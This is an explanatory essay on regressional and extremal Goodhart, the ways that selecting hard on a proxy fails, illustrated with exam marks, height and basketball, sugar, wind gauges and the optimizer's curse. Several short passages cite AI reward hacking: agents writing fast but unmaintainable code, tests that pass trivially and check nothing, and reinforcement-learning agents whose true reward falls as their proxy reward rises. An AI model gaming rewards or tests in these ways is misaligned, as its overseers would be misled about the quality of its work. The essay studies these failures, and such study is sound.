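# Extremal and regressional Goodhart: two ways that optimising a proxy fails

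## Proxies, goals and the two kinds of failure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people base their choices on it. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. Later writers applied it to school exams, hospital targets and the training of AI systems, and by then the phrase covered several mechanisms. These have little in common except their result, which is that somebody raises a measure and the thing they cared about does not improve to match. Regressional and extremal Goodhart are two of these mechanisms. Picking options by their score is enough to cause either one, even if nobody cheats or tampers with the measure.

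### Goals, proxies and selection

A university wants students who know mathematics well, but it can see only their marks in one entrance exam. Knowledge is the goal, V, which is the quantity the university wants to be high. The exam mark is the proxy, U, which is the measurable quantity it optimises instead. If both are on a scale from 0 to 100, the error is the difference between them, X = U − V. A candidate whose knowledge deserves a 70 might score 78 because topics they knew well came up, which is an error of +8. Another who deserves a 70 might score 62 after sleeping badly, which is an error of −8.

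The university optimises by selecting. It can admit everyone with a mark of at least 80, or it can admit the top 5 per cent. It can also use best-of-k selection, which means drawing k candidates at random and keeping the one with the highest mark. A prize for the best script in a class of 30 is roughly best-of-30. Selection pressure is the strength of the filter, so it rises when the threshold goes from 80 to 90, or when the class grows from 30 to 3,000. Raising it changes who gets through, but not how much mathematics anyone knows or what mark they have.

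Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they rise together exactly, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. Correlation summarises the whole population, and most candidates have middling marks, so a strong correlation can hold even if the few at the very top don't follow the pattern. The conditional mean, E[V | U = u], is more useful for selecting candidates. It is the average goal value among options with a given proxy value. Here E[V | U = 90] is the average knowledge of candidates who scored 90, which is what the university can expect when it admits one of them.

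The normal distribution is a bell curve, and marks in a large exam often roughly follow it. It is symmetric around its mean, and the standard deviation measures its width. About 95 per cent of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and only about one in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above it. Two quantities are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. A plot of one against the other is an oval cloud of points, which tilts upwards when the correlation is positive.

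### From monetary targets to a taxonomy

Goodhart had central banks in mind. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled how they adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s. The banks wanted low inflation but could not set it directly. Each therefore targeted the monetary aggregate (a way of counting the money in the economy) that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened some of them anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen.

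He summed this up at a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia held in Sydney in July 1975. "Any observed statistical regularity", he wrote, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to his conference paper, *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*. Goodhart meant the sentence as a joke with some limited observation behind it. In an interview for the book *Tickbox*, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, he remarked that people know him better for this throwaway line than for all his academic articles. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

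Goodhart attributed the collapse to people's reactions. His entry places the law close to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a relationship estimated under one policy will shift under another because people adapt to the new rules. Goodhart added that the authorities adapt too, because they want to show that they have met the targets they set. He kept to this explanation much later. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and publishes the formula. The next cohort of people then alter their own data, at some cost to themselves, to get a more favourable prediction.

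But some of what Goodhart saw in 1975 could have happened even if nobody had reacted to the target. A central bank that picks the monetary aggregate with the steadiest record is picking partly on luck. Luck does not carry over to the following years, so we should expect the chosen aggregate to fall further from its past record than the ones the bank passed over. Reactions may still have played a part, but an unusually large breakdown in the chosen target is weak evidence for them, because selection alone produces the same pattern.

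Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, distinguished these mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post of 30 December 2017. He proposed that Goodhart's sentence covers at least four ways in which a proxy can fail, and gave them the names still used today: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The following March, he and David Manheim turned the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The paper keeps the four names, adds subtypes, and changes the notation from V for the goal and U for the proxy to G for the goal and M for the metric.

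Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. In Garrabrant's version, from MIRI's 2018 announcement *New paper*, the proxy U is the goal V plus noise X, or U = V + X. An option with a very large U probably has both a large V and a large X, so V is predictably smaller than U. For example, a university that admits only candidates with marks above 95 gets good mathematicians who also did better than usual in the exam.

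Extremal Goodhart occurs because the link between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme proxy values. People observed the link in the typical region, which is the range of common proxy values. Options with an enormous U are few and may have come about in some unusual way. Because they are few, they can have a low V without disturbing the overall correlation, according to MIRI's announcement. For example, perfect marks in an entrance exam might go mostly to people who have memorised every past paper and understand rather little. If only three candidates in ten years had got perfect marks, this pattern would hardly show in the university's records.

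Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, as when a teacher raises the grades in the register but the pupils learn nothing more. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent, who has a different goal and knows something about the proxy, arranges for high proxy values to serve that goal. An example is a candidate who buys the exam paper in advance.

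Causal Goodhart therefore requires an intervention and adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, while regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone. Manheim and Garrabrant show this with a simple case in which a "regulator", their word for whoever is optimising, fixes a threshold c and keeps every state of the system whose metric reaches it. This selection is enough for regressional and extremal effects to appear. Garrabrant's post offers a test for causal Goodhart, which is whether the failure disappears when one picks a case that already has a high proxy value instead of raising the proxy. For example, picking the best of a set of finished scripts cannot produce the failure that the teacher with the register produces.

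In practice the mechanisms overlap. Adversaries often exploit the extremal effect, because it is easier to arrange a few extreme cases than the whole population. The regressional effect is present whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, objects to including the regressional effect under Goodhart's law. It argues that the effect does not feel like something the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it becomes very wide. This seems right historically. Garrabrant himself took the adversarial mechanism to be the main one behind Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. But there is a practical reason to keep the regressional and extremal effects together. Anyone who selects hard on an imperfect proxy will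 face the regressional effect and may face the extremal one, and the symptom is the same in both cases, since the chosen option turns out worse than its score. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, likewise grouped the two as mistakes of over-optimisation. He thought such mistakes should be avoidable, although he agreed with Garrabrant that the regressional effect is unavoidable as long as the optimisation is unconstrained.

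### Height and basketball

The best-known illustration of the difference came from a reader of Garrabrant's post and starts from the fact that taller people tend to be better at basketball. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, had already used this fact to show that the most extreme cases on a predictor are rarely the most extreme on the outcome. The average player in the NBA, the top American professional league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in it.

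In the comments under the post, a reader who signs as Unnamed illustrated this with two cases. The example of regressional Goodhart is a man in his twenties picked at random from those who are 7 feet tall (2.13 metres). He would probably be pretty good at basketball, though not good enough for the NBA, and the league's most valuable player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres). The example of extremal Goodhart is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres). He reached that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22. He would have struggled to play basketball at all.

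Height and basketball ability have no common unit, so one cannot be subtracted from the other to get the error. Garrabrant compares ranks instead. A typical man in the tallest 1 per cent is a worse player than a typical member of the best 1 per cent of players. Someone who chooses by height therefore gets a man who ranks higher for height than for play. The gap between the two ranks is the error, and selecting for height also selects for it. Ability also depends on speed, coordination and years of practice, which choosing by height does not select for.

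A scout is still right to prefer a 7-foot stranger to a 6-foot one, because among ordinary men the taller one is more likely to be the better player. He goes wrong only if he expects a champion. For Wadlow, the relationship between height and ability no longer holds. The line that relates the two among ordinary men, extended to 8 feet 11 inches, predicts a player better than any who has ever lived, but it is based on men who grew tall in the usual way, and Wadlow did not. Including him in the data would barely have changed the correlation, since he is one man among many millions.

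The example doesn't show where the link between height and ability breaks down. It may hold well past 7 feet or weaken sooner, and men that tall are too rare for anyone to say with much confidence. A scout who looks only at the ordinary range of heights could predict roughly how far the 7-foot man will fall short of the champion, but he would have no such warning about Wadlow.

Not all authors keep to Garrabrant's distinction. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a paper on AI systems that obtain high scores without doing the intended work, uses his terms but applies "regressional" to any proxy that correlates with the objective in training and whose correlation then degrades under optimisation pressure. Its example is a coding agent told to make a program fast. Under ordinary effort speed goes with good engineering, but under hard optimisation the agent writes code that is fast and impossible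 to maintain. By Garrabrant's definitions this is closer to extremal Goodhart (Wadlow) than to regressional Goodhart (the 7-foot man), because the relation between speed and quality has changed. The paper reserves "extremal" for cases where further optimisation makes the outcome actively worse. It therefore defines the failure by how bad the result is, whereas Garrabrant defined it by whether the selected options lie outside the ordinary range in which the correlation was observed.

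His post also gives a mathematical way to tell the two effects apart. If V and U are correlated dimensions of a multivariate normal distribution, only the regressional effect remains. Garrabrant stated this in one sentence without deriving it, and it is not obvious. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so someone who compares enough options will eventually find one with a proxy value as far outside the ordinary range as they like, which is where the basketball example suggests trouble should appear. It remains to explain why the proxy stays linked to the goal at such extremes when the two are jointly normal, and why selected error still causes a shortfall there.

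## Regressional Goodhart: selecting the error along with the goal

Suppose the university's exam is fair in the usual sense, so that candidates who deserve a 70 score 70 on average, and likewise for every other level of knowledge. The errors then cancel out among candidates with the same knowledge, but candidates who get a high mark, such as 80, still deserve less than that on average, because more of them had a good day than a bad one.

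Garrabrant's definition covers both this overestimate and the loss from using a proxy, such as height, that is correlated with the goal but does not estimate it. Selecting by such a proxy yields less of the goal than selecting on the goal itself.

### How much of a high mark is error

Suppose the average candidate deserves a 50, and we measure marks as distances from that average. Knowledge V and error X are then normal variables with mean zero. We also assume they are independent, so a candidate's luck has nothing to do with how much they know. The standard deviation is 10 marks for knowledge and 5 for error.

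A candidate who scores 80 might deserve a 70 and have gained ten marks by luck, or deserve a 90 and have lost ten. A gain of ten is as likely as a loss of ten. But a 70 is two standard deviations above average and a 90 is four, and on a bell curve candidates who deserve a 70 are about 400 times as common as those who deserve a 90. So when a mark of 80 is off by ten, it is almost always too high.

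The exact size of the effect takes a few lines of algebra. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance of two quantities is their correlation before anyone rescales it to run from −1 to 1. Because V and X are independent, the variance of the mark U = V + X is Var(V) + Var(X), and the covariance of V with U is simply Var(V). Now write b for the fraction Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), and let R = V − bU be what remains of the goal after subtracting b times the proxy. The covariance of R with U is

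Var(V) − b · (Var(V) + Var(X)) = 0.

For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence. R therefore averages zero whatever the mark is, which leaves

E[V | U = u] = b · u = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction b is the share of the variation in marks that comes from knowledge, which here is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If a candidate scores 30 marks above average, we expect 24 of those marks to come from knowledge and 6 from error. On the original scale, candidates who score 80 deserve 74 on average. The marks they deserve vary around 74 with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so roughly one in eleven of them deserves more than 80.

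A noisier exam produces a larger shortfall. If the standard deviation of the error is 10 instead of 5, b falls to one half, and the expected true value for a measured 30 is 15. If the standard deviation is only 1, the expected true value is 29.7. The shortfall shrinks as the error does, but it is zero only if there is no error.

### When the proxy is not an estimate

Garrabrant's comparison of the tallest men with the best players applies to any top p per cent. A typical member of the top p per cent by proxy has a lower goal value than a typical member of the top p per cent by goal. If "typical" means average, this follows because the top p per cent by goal has the highest average goal value of any group that size, so the group picked by proxy can at best equal it. In the exam example, the top 1 per cent by knowledge deserve 76.7 on average and the top 1 per cent by mark deserve 73.8. The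 university loses about three marks on average because it cannot see knowledge directly.

This loss is more stubborn than the overestimate. The university could replace every mark by the expected knowledge behind it, so that an 80 becomes a 74. The adjusted marks would no longer overstate anything on average. But the order of the candidates would be the same as before, so the same people would get in and they would know the same amount of mathematics. (Even the correction of the forecast is less secure than it looks: Demski, in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian adjustment fully beats the regressional effect.)

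Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect the most fundamental of the four because no choice of measure avoids it. This is true if an imperfect proxy is one that sometimes ranks options in the wrong order. An exam that gave everyone half the mark they deserved would still rank the candidates perfectly, so the right ones would be admitted. If the ranking has mistakes around the cut-off, some weaker candidates take the places of stronger ones. Better exams reduce these swaps, but only a perfect ranking removes them.

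### Older forms of the idea

Garrabrant did not claim to have discovered the regressional effect. He lists regression to the mean, the winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and Lewis's diverging tails as examples of it. All four share the same arithmetic but come from different settings.

Regression to the mean is the most general. A comment under Lewis's essay states that if two variables correlate less than perfectly, extreme values on one go with somewhat less extreme values on the other. For normal variables, the expected distance of one from its average is the other's distance multiplied by their correlation, with both distances measured in standard deviations. In the exam example, marks and knowledge have a correlation of 0.89, and a mark of 80 is 2.7 standard deviations above average. The expected knowledge is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above average, which is 24 marks, as before.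 The rule also works in the other direction. Candidates whose knowledge is 3 standard deviations above average get marks that are, on average, only 2.7 standard deviations above average. This happens even without selection, for example when a class sits the same exam twice.

The optimizer's curse is the regression to the mean that occurs when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value. The name comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper on decision analysis, the practice of estimating the value of each alternative before choosing. Suppose a firm compares three projects whose true values are all zero. Its estimates are unbiased, and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the firm picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, so the firm should expect a disappointment of 0.85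 standard deviations (1.54 with ten such projects). In the shrinkage formula, Var(V) is zero because the projects' true values do not differ, so b is also zero and a high estimate consists entirely of error.

The result does not depend on the bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Here, C is the chosen project and B is the truly best one.

1. C is worth no more than B. So the estimate for C minus the value of C is at least the estimate for C minus the value of B.
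2. The estimate for C is at least as high as the estimate for B, or the firm would have chosen B. So the quantity in step 1 is also at least the estimate for B minus the value of B.
3. The estimates are unbiased, so the estimate for B minus the value of B averages zero.

The overestimate for C therefore averages zero or more. The average is zero only if errors never push another project ahead of B. The *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart* treats the same inequality as one way of stating regressional Goodhart.

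The overestimate is largest when the three projects have equal true values, because no project is better than the others. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the firm picks the best project 73 per cent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. The 2006 paper gave this overestimate as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed a fault in the simulation. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the firm picks the best project 92 per cent of the time, and the corrected overestimate is 0.21. So the curse fades more slowly than the original paper suggested as the true values move further apart, and a good record of choosing the right project does not show that the forecasts are sound.

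Errors that all the options share do much less harm, because only the part of the error that differs between options affects which one is selected. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project, all valued with the same guess at the chance of technical success. If the guess is too high, every estimate rises but the ranking stays the same. Likewise, an exam that is too hard for everyone lowers the marks without changing who comes top.

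Repeating the decision many times doesn't help either. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer’s curse*, describes a decision tree in which somebody chooses between two options at each of many branches and then averages over the branches to value the whole tree. The errors don't average out, because each branch contributes the estimate for the option chosen there, and those estimates are too high on average.

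The winner's curse arises from the same kind of selection, even though nobody compares the options. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but each bidder has only a private estimate of that worth. Charness and Levin describe systematic overbidding in such auctions, with an expected loss, as one of the most robust findings in the field. If ten oil companies bid for a field worth 100 million, each bids its honest estimate, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 million, a winner who pays its bid will pay about 115 million on average. As with the ten equal projects, every estimate is unbiased, but the auction selects the highest. A reader of Gelman's post recalls a book from the 1950s that described the reverse case, in which the lowest bidder for a building or supply contract has probably underestimated the cost.

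Lewis asked a slightly different question, about who comes first. His essay "Why the tails come apart", first posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 August 2014, starts from the fact that the fastest servers in tennis are good players but not the very best. One explanation is that a useful trait becomes harmful in excess, as when great height reduces a player's agility. That would be an extremal failure. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but he thinks the pattern is too widespread for every case to involve one. He explains the pattern by counting people.

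In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are 3 above. About eleven of those 500 will also be 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but probably none of the ten will be. The ten are richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the 500. The most intelligent person is therefore unlikely to be the richest, even though more intelligence never makes anyone poorer in this model.

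Lewis mistakenly writes that with an R-square of 0.5, a person 4 standard deviations above average on the predictor will be only 2 above on the outcome. The predictor score should be multiplied by the correlation, and R-square is the correlation squared, so his numbers fit a correlation of 0.5. An R-square of 0.5 would give about 2.8. His argument still holds, but the drop is smaller than he says.

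Commenters on Lewis's essay also worked on the chance that the option with the highest proxy score is also the best by the true goal. For two options drawn from a normal distribution with correlation r, one commenter gave this chance as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. With the exam's correlation of 0.89, the better mathematician of a random pair gets the higher mark about 85 per cent of the time. The chance falls with more candidates. Another commenter found a 1960 proof that the extremes of two correlated variables become independent as the number of options grows. So for normal variables, someone who searches widely enough should expect to miss the single best option unless the proxy is perfect.

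### Why the highest score is usually still the best bet

Garrabrant calls the regressional effect by far the most benign of his four because picking the top scorer can still be the best available choice, even when another option is better. In the exam example, expected knowledge is 0.8 times as far from average as the mark is, so it keeps rising with the mark. Candidates who score 80 deserve a 74 on average, and those who score 90 deserve an 82. The shortfall grows from 6 marks to 8, but the higher scorers still know more mathematics on average. Gelman similarly says of the optimizer's curse that the fault lies in naively forecasting how well the decisions will turn out, not in the decisions themselves. Lewis applies the point to charities. Some other charity is probably better than the one that looks best, but nobody knows which, so the one that looks best is still the best bet.

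The argument assumes that the errors are about the same size for every option. A comment under Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* describes a case where they are not. Ten boxes hold gold coins, and each has a label that gives the number of coins plus a random error. One box has no error, and its label reads 50. The other nine boxes hold 45 coins each, and their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction. The highest of those labels reads 60, so someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

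The shrinkage formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose one candidate scores 80 in the full exam and another scores 85 in a short test whose error has a standard deviation of 10. Their expected goal values are 74 and 67.5, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. The university can avoid this mistake by ranking candidates by expected goal value instead of raw score, if it knows how noisy each test is.

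The shape of the error distribution also matters, and it is harder to check. The conditional mean rises linearly here because V and X are both normal. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, a very high score may be almost entirely error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) shows that when the reward used to train an AI system has heavy-tailed error, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while doing no better at the goal than the model they started from. Garrabrant's advice to take the option with the largest proxy value therefore depends on the error distribution, which someone who sees only the proxy may not know.

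### Whether the effect deserves Goodhart's name

In the published reply to Garrabrant, the objection to this category rests on whether anything has gone wrong if the highest proxy score is still the best bet. Its author tests Strathern's and Goodhart's own wordings of the law on the basketball case, supposing that taller men play better on average, even among the very tall. Height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected by it, and it is no worse among the very tall, so it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. All that remains is that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure, which the author thinks is obvious even to someone who has never heard of Goodhart. The author would rather keep Goodhart's name for failures beyond that unavoidable loss, because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong.

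This is correct as far as the wording of the law goes, at least for normal variables. Each extra mark corresponds to 0.8 of a mark of knowledge among both the best candidates and the average ones.

But it would not look that way from the admissions office. The reply mentions, but sets aside, that a correlation usually falls when one looks only at a narrow range of one variable. In the exam example, the correlation between mark and knowledge falls from 0.89 among all candidates to about 0.53 among the top 1 per cent by mark. A university learns how its own students turn out but rarely hears about the people it rejected, so it would find that its students' marks overstate what they know and predict knowledge much less well than marks did in a trial on the general population. This looks much like a regularity collapsing under pressure, and an office that knew only about gaming and cheating would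 start looking for cheating.

The line proposed in the reply is also hard to draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether the law holds depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, which is the error X. With a long-tailed discrepancy, optimising the measure can even be counterproductive for the goal. So selecting the error along with the goal may lose the university a few marks, or it may produce a clear case of Goodhart's law. If only severe failures counted as Goodhart's law, we would have to know the tail of the error, where data are scarcest, before we could say which phenomenon we had.

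## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the region where the proxy was learned

In the exam example, the university can learn from middling candidates that each extra exam mark predicts 0.8 of a mark more knowledge, and the same rule works for the best candidates. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a rule learned in the typical region fails at extreme proxy values, and someone selects hard enough to reach them.

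### Why the correlation gives no warning

A positive correlation between proxy and goal in one reference population does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk from AI, states this formally. People measure the correlation mostly on ordinary cases, and a small calculation shows how little extreme cases affect it.

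Suppose 100,000 candidates sit the exam. The ten with the highest marks, all above 91, have memorised past papers and know no more mathematics than the average candidate. Their knowledge would earn them a 50, but the rule predicts about 85. These ten lower the correlation between mark and knowledge by less than 0.001 from 0.894, so it would be easy to miss them by looking only at the correlation. But a university that selects by mark would admit them first.

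| Candidates admitted | Average knowledge if the rule holds throughout | Average knowledge if the top ten are crammers |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| Top 100 | 80.1 | 76.6 |
| Top 10 | 85.4 | 50 |

The university barely suffers if it admits 1,000 people, and it still gains by narrowing the intake to 100. If it admits only ten, none of them is better than average. Extremal Goodhart is therefore more than a severe form of the regressional effect. When a reader asked Garrabrant whether one was a special case of the other, he answered that under extremal Goodhart the optimisation can actively work against you. In his mathematical example, a normal distribution cut off by a circle, mild selection finds options with a high goal value, but very strong selection finds options with a low one.

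So far, the argument shows only that the link could fail at very high proxy values without anyone noticing. Garrabrant also gives a reason to expect that it will. He thinks patterns tend to break along simple boundaries, and "all the cases where the proxy is very large" has a simple boundary. This is a rule of thumb that he does not prove. It is most plausible when ordinary means cannot produce a huge proxy value, so anything with one must have got it some other way, as Wadlow did.

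### When the rule is too simple

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two subtypes, one of which they call model insufficiency. Here the same relationship between proxy and goal holds everywhere, but people have learned only a rough version of it, either because they had too few observations or because they preferred a simple measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G(s) + G′(s), where s is a state of the system, M is the metric, G is the goal, and G′ is the error that comes from simplifying (not a derivative). The error is small in the states people have observed, but selection moves the system towards states where it is large.

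Garrabrant's example is sugar. Our ancestors had little of it, and eating it was correlated with nutrition and survival, so humans evolved to like it. People can now get as much as they want, and they eat enough to harm their health.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let u be the amount of sugar in a person's diet and V the good it does them, and suppose that

V = u − 0.1u².

Suppose also that our ancestors' diets were spread evenly between u = 0 and u = 1. The straight line that best fits those diets is V ≈ 0.9u + 0.017. Within that range the line is never off by more than 0.017, and the correlation between u and V is 0.9996, which few real proxies come close to.

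| Sugar, u | Benefit predicted by the line | True benefit, V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.52 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.02 | 0 |

An extra unit of sugar adds benefit at a rate of 1 − 0.2u. This rate is zero at u = 5, where V peaks at 2.5. At u = 10, the term −0.1u² cancels the whole benefit, and beyond that sugar does net harm. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same problem in machine learning, when someone fits a low-degree polynomial (a formula with only low powers of u) because the higher powers contribute little to the observed data. The higher powers grow faster, so they matter more as selection raises u. In the sugar example, the size of the neglected term, 0.1u², is 0.1 at u = 1 and 10 at u = 10.

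This example has no regressional effect, because diets with the same amount of sugar always have the same benefit. Up to u = 5, the proxy ranks the diets perfectly. The line already overstates the benefit at u = 2, but choosing the diet with more sugar is still right there.

The choice of definition for "extremal" therefore matters. Under Garrabrant's definition, the failure starts soon after u = 1, whereas *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* requires the outcome to get worse, which starts only at u = 5. That paper's example is a coding agent told to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, which writes tests that pass trivially and check nothing. The later starting point is easier to recognise, but the forecasts are already wrong well before u = 5.

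### How much the observed range can reveal

With perfect data, a careful statistician would spot the curve in the sugar example, since the benefit of extra sugar falls from 1 to 0.8 per unit within the observed range. Noisy data makes this much harder. Suppose there are 100 observations, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. The true coefficient of u² is −0.1, but a typical 95 per cent interval for it would run from about −0.36 to +0.16. The benefit peaks before u = 2 if the coefficient is at the lower end of that interval, and never peaks if it is at the upper end. The statistician would need around 700 observations for the estimated coefficient to be typically two standard errors from zero.

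Even this assumes that the statistician knows the curve is a parabola. Suppose the true formula also contains a term −0.001u⁶. Within the observed range, this changes V by at most 0.001, which nobody would detect. But it moves the peak from u = 5 to about u = 2.4.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy will fail, because far more formulas fit a finite sample than are correct. This is convincing when nobody knows the form of the underlying rule, as is usually the case with human preferences or a complicated economy. But it does not hold for every proxy. An engineer who loads a steel beam knows from theory roughly where it will stop behaving like a spring, without having to overload that beam to find out.

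### When the rule itself changes

The other subtype is a change of regime. People may have learned the relationship correctly for the region they observed, but a different relationship holds beyond some threshold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the goal equals M + x when the metric M is at most a, and M + y when M is above a. Someone who has only seen cases below a can estimate x as precisely as they like and still know nothing about y.

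Both of their examples concern wind. In one, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the relationship between measured wind speed and damage changes near the top of its scale. Suppose an instrument designed for winds of up to 40 metres per second reads 41 in winds of both 45 and 60. Someone who judges storms by the readings will treat the two as equally destructive.

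In the other example, the process behind the numbers changes while the instrument still works. Near the ground, friction slows the air, and wind speed depends on height differently than it does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. Someone who uses height as a proxy for wind speed could learn the correct rule for low altitudes and still be wrong about high ones. Wadlow's case is similar. Resource limits can also create a threshold.

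Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a case that resembles a change of regime, in which the proxy and the goal have a shared cause that nobody has taken into account. For example, taller children in a primary school know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. A teacher who picks the tallest children will mostly get the oldest, who have larger vocabularies. Once this selection has left only eleven-year-olds, choosing the taller ones no longer helps, because height has little to do with vocabulary among children of the same age.

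The line between model insufficiency and a change of regime is not sharp. A single formula with an "if" in it can describe a change of regime, so the failure can also be described as fitting too simple a model. The paper itself puts a neglected polynomial term under model insufficiency, but later counts nonlinearity in an ignored cause as a change of regime. The distinction is still useful in practice because better data from the ordinary range can reveal a curve that already bends there, but not a change that starts only beyond it.

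### Interpolation and extrapolation

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, relates the two Goodhart effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation means estimating a value between observed points, and extrapolation means estimating a value beyond them. A university can learn from ordinary candidates how far a mark of 65 overstates their knowledge and apply this to the next candidate who scores 65, but it has no such evidence about a mark that no candidate has ever had. A reward model can go wrong in the same way on outputs unlike those in its training data.

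The comparison is loose. A university that applies the fraction 0.8 to the highest mark in its history is also extrapolating, even if only the regressional effect is present. It gets the right answer because marks and knowledge are jointly normal in the example, so the fraction is the same everywhere. Extrapolation therefore causes extremal Goodhart only when the rule fails in the new region.

Demski and Garrabrant consider the extremal effect harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change as optimisation gets stronger. The regressional shortfall in the exam example is present from the start and grows steadily, so anyone who measures it among candidates slightly above average can predict it for the best ones. With extremal Goodhart, there may be nothing to measure under weak optimisation. The survey suggests that the four Goodhart effects tend to appear at successively higher levels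 of optimisation, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this is right, a proxy's good record under mild selection is weak evidence of how it will perform under strong selection.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) report some experimental evidence for sharp changes. They built four simulated environments in which AI agents learned by trial and error to increase a proxy reward that differed from the true one. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing model size or training length. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. The agents acted on their environments, so causal Goodhart may have contributed, and the experiments do not isolate the extremal effect. But they do show that true reward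 can fall abruptly after a series of good results from weaker agents.

The sugar example shows that a failure can also be gradual and still take people by surprise. Raising u from 1 to 2 adds 0.7 to the benefit, and the next three steps add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The step from 5 to 6 reduces the benefit by 0.1. Someone who raised the dose one unit at a time and checked the benefit after each step would see the gains shrinking and stop in time, but someone who trusted the line and went straight to 10 would miss that warning.

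Manheim recommends this kind of caution in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, advising external checks on the results before going far in the direction the metric favours, especially outside the sample. He considers detecting regime changes a difficult but well-defined problem. His advice works well for a gentle curve, but for a sudden change of regime it works only if the first step across the threshold does little damage, because every earlier step looks fine.

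Demski and Garrabrant think Bayesian reasoning would solve the problem in principle. A Bayesian gives each possible rule a weight before seeing any data, adjusts the weights as data come in, and uses them to average the rules' predictions. If some of the rules bend downwards, the Bayesian will expect less from ten units of sugar than the straight line predicts. But the true rule, or something close to it, has to be among those considered. A Bayesian who considers only straight lines will become more and more confident in a wrong one. Demski and Garrabrant worry about this more with the extremal effect than with the regressional one. They also doubt that anyone should trust initial weights to judge proposals that have been heavily optimised to look good by those same weights. Such optimisation tends to find proposals that the weights overrate.

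### Is it Goodhart's law, and is "extremal" the right word?

A commenter on Garrabrant's post thought the sugar example was wrong. Sugar stood for calories, which our ancestors needed, and they would have benefited from eating more of it. The commenter saw the problem as an evolved, open-ended liking for something that eventually does harm, not as a hacked signal. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen the example for exactly this reason. Humans "learned" that sugar was good when it was scarce, and the proxy stopped working after they got better at obtaining it.

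The discussion then turned to a broader objection that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is not Goodhart's law at all. The objector wanted to keep the term for cases where either the signal or the value stays within the familiar range but the two no longer have their usual relationship. For example, an artificial sweetener tastes about as sweet as sugar but supplies hardly any calories.

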